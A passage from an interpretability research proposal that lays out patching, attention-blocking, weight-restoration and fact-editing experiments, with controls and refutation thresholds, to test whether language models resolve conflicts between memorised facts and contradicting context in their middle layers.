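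Kadu and colleagues applied the test to heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The contrast was typically 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, so the two heads' effects were nearly additive, although the largest contrast in a typical run reached 17%. This is encouraging for patching in general, but the task involved no stored facts, and holding the later head fixed excludes any influence the earlier head has on what the later one writes. Patching one component at a time also misses more as the number of components grows. In an idealised case, Kadu and colleagues proved that it can't detect some of the dimensions of a broad class of possible mechanisms. The undetectable share is 30% with two components and 71% with five, and a distributed decision would involve many more than five.

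### Blocking attention from a given layer on

Experiments that block attention usually do so in a window of layers, such as the nine-layer window in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). Blocking attention from layer $\ell$ through the top layer, for each $\ell$ in turn, would show by which layer the model has received all the information it needs.

Three such blocks are useful in the atlas run, where the model normally answers "Rome". One stops the last token from attending to the sentence about Rome, another stops the second mention of the Eiffel Tower from attending to that sentence, and the third stops the last token from attending to the Eiffel Tower. If blocking the last token's access to the sentence from layer 22 on brings back "Paris", the conflict was still unresolved after the middle third. If it changes nothing, the information needed from that sentence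 had already moved to other tokens.

Ding found that the tokens in between can pass on an overridden value even when the last token has no access to the original statement. Hochman and colleagues found that about 15% of their paths needed correct information about the subject to move to later tokens as early as the first layer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a rerun of Ortu and colleagues' experiments, reports that the relation's tokens in the false statement seemed to influence the factual answer more than the subject's tokens did. Each block should therefore have a second version that covers all later tokens, not just the last one.

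### Restoring and rewriting weights

Further training creates a different conflict, with no contradicting sentence in the prompt. The researcher trains the model on documents that place the tower in Rome, then restores the original weights in one layer at a time, and afterwards in each third of the network. As in weight grafting, the researcher can restore them only while the model processes the subject or only at the last token. The new answer depends on the layers whose restoration brings back "Paris".

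This experiment isn't informative for a single-layer edit, because restoring the edited layer just subtracts the update. After ordinary training, it shows which layers contain the weights that favour Rome, but the model might compare the two answers in other layers. A result pointing to late layers would therefore count against the middle-layer claim only for conflicts that training creates, and only together with patching results from the same trained model.

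The last experiment is to write the same fact into the MLP of each layer in turn. As before, only the comparison between layers is informative, and each edit has to be close to the best possible one for its layer. Wang and Veitch's results are a reason to evaluate text the model generates freely as well as its scores on fixed answers. The heads they selected with probes did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice scores, but not when the model generated its own text.

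Success on the original prompt is nearly uniform across layers in GPT-J, so other tests have to do most of the work. Paraphrases show whether the edit depends on the wording, and implications, such as the language of the street signs near the tower, show whether other computations use the new location. To measure damage to similar subjects, Hase and colleagues use a neighbourhood score:

$$1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

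Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer for another landmark, and a score of 1 means the edit did not change it. If the edit raises the probability of "Rome" for the Louvre from 0.02 to 0.12, the score is 1 − 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

Finally, the researcher tries to recover "Paris" from each edited model without changing its weights or mentioning Paris. If much less can be recovered after edits before layer 11 than after later edits, the early edits probably stop the model from retrieving Paris at all. This experiment is the weakest at separating the hypotheses because a strong enough edit can outweigh the old answer at almost any layer.

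### What each hypothesis predicts

| Experiment | Early replacement | Middle selection | Late competition | Distributed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the subject | Large effect by layer 10 | Small effect at all layers | Small effect at all layers | Moderate effect at many layers |
| Patch the last token | Rises when the last token reads the subject | Rises mostly in layers 11 to 21 | Rises mostly after layer 21 | Rises slowly, also for single facts |
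| Insert a last-token vector from another conflict | Doesn't switch the answer | Switches it in layers 11 to 21 | Doesn't switch it before the late layers | Shifts the balance a little at many layers |
| Block the subject's access to the sentence | Brings back Paris if the block starts early | Little effect | Little effect | Partial effect |
| Block the last token's access to the sentence | Little effect | Brings back Paris only if the block starts by layer 21 | Brings back Paris even if the block starts at layer 22 | Effect shrinks gradually as the block starts later |
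| Restore original weights after training | Layers 1 to 10 at the subject are enough | Layers 11 to 21 at the last token are enough | Layers 22 to 32 at the last token are enough | No third is enough |
| Write the fact at every layer | Paris is hard to recover after early edits only | Implications fail abruptly for edits after layer 21 | Paris is recoverable after most edits | Gradual changes, with no clear boundary |

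No single row distinguishes all four. For example, patching the last token could give nearly the same curve under early replacement as under middle selection, because the last token normally collects information about the subject in the middle layers. The subject row distinguishes these two.

### Controls

Each of these controls removes a simpler explanation for a positive result:

| Control | What it rules out |
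|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer | Any large disturbance would switch the answer |
| The same patches between prompts without a contradiction | The curve shows only ordinary recall |
| Vectors from unrelated facts | The patch works only because it carries the word "Rome" |
| Several paraphrases of each prompt | The result depends on one wording |
| Subjects kept aside until the end | The researcher chose layers or directions that happen to suit the test facts |
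| Groups of layers, compared with single layers and random groups | One layer gets the credit for the work of several, or any group of that size would do |
| Several model families | The result is peculiar to one model |
| A copy trained equally long on other text | Training moved components for reasons unrelated to the new fact |

Some of these experiments have already changed conclusions. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of calculating a direction that steers a model towards the newer of two facts. On all their data, one method led by 14 and 15 percentage points in the two Qwen models. On held-out subjects, its lead disappeared in one model and shrank to 6 points in the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

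Their results also show why steering needs controls at every layer. In early layers, a date shifted the last token's vector in nearly the same direction across questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. At the best patching layer, the similarity was only about 0.45. The success of a fixed steering vector closely tracked this similarity. A layer can therefore look important for steering because its vectors shift uniformly, even if no conflict is resolved there.

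The 30 heads selected in *Where Knowledge Collides* may have outperformed single layers because the researchers chose individual heads or because they drew on several layers. The paper notes that it didn't separate these explanations. Testing the 30 strongest heads and 30 random heads from each third of the layers would separate them. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, because a group can block interfering signals between its layers or complete a computation that no single layer can complete alone. A group effect much larger than the sum of the single-layer effects is evidence that the decision is distributed across layers.

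Testing several model families on the same facts is hard. Hossain and colleagues found 1,287 changes of office-holder that were a conflict for at least one of their four models, but only 6 that were a conflict for all four. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* deals with a milder version of this problem. It tests its models on 672 facts that they all complete correctly, then on each model's own set of correct facts, and finds similar patterns. Researchers could likewise use a small shared set of conflicts and a larger set for each model.

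### Results that would refute the middle-layer claim

The researcher has to set strict thresholds before looking at the final data. Kadu and colleagues registered theirs before a replication, but one limit was more than ten times the value they had already measured, which made it easy to meet. For the middle-layer claim, it is reasonable to require that at least half of the rise in the last-token curve falls in layers 11 to 21, in both directions and for most individual facts. The rise should also differ clearly from the one in ordinary recall.

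The claim that the conflict is resolved in the middle layers fails if blocking access to the contradicting sentence from layer 22 on brings back "Paris" for most of the held-out facts, in most of the model families. The model would then still depend on that sentence in later layers to keep "Rome" ahead. The claim also fails if the subject's vectors from layer 10 are enough to switch most answers, because the new answer would then have displaced the old one before the middle layers. If the new answer's lead instead rises slowly for individual facts, with no third of the layers contributing half of the rise, the decision is distributed across the layers and the claim is also wrong.

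A mixed result is quite likely. Vectors from other conflicts might switch the answer in layers 11 to 21, while late blocking still brings back "Paris". That would mean the model selects a source in the middle layers and brings in the answer later, much as Minder and colleagues found with explicit instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. The claim would then hold only for the choice between the prompt and memory. There would be little reason to keep even this narrower claim if vectors from other conflicts had no more effect in the middle layers than random vectors of the same length.
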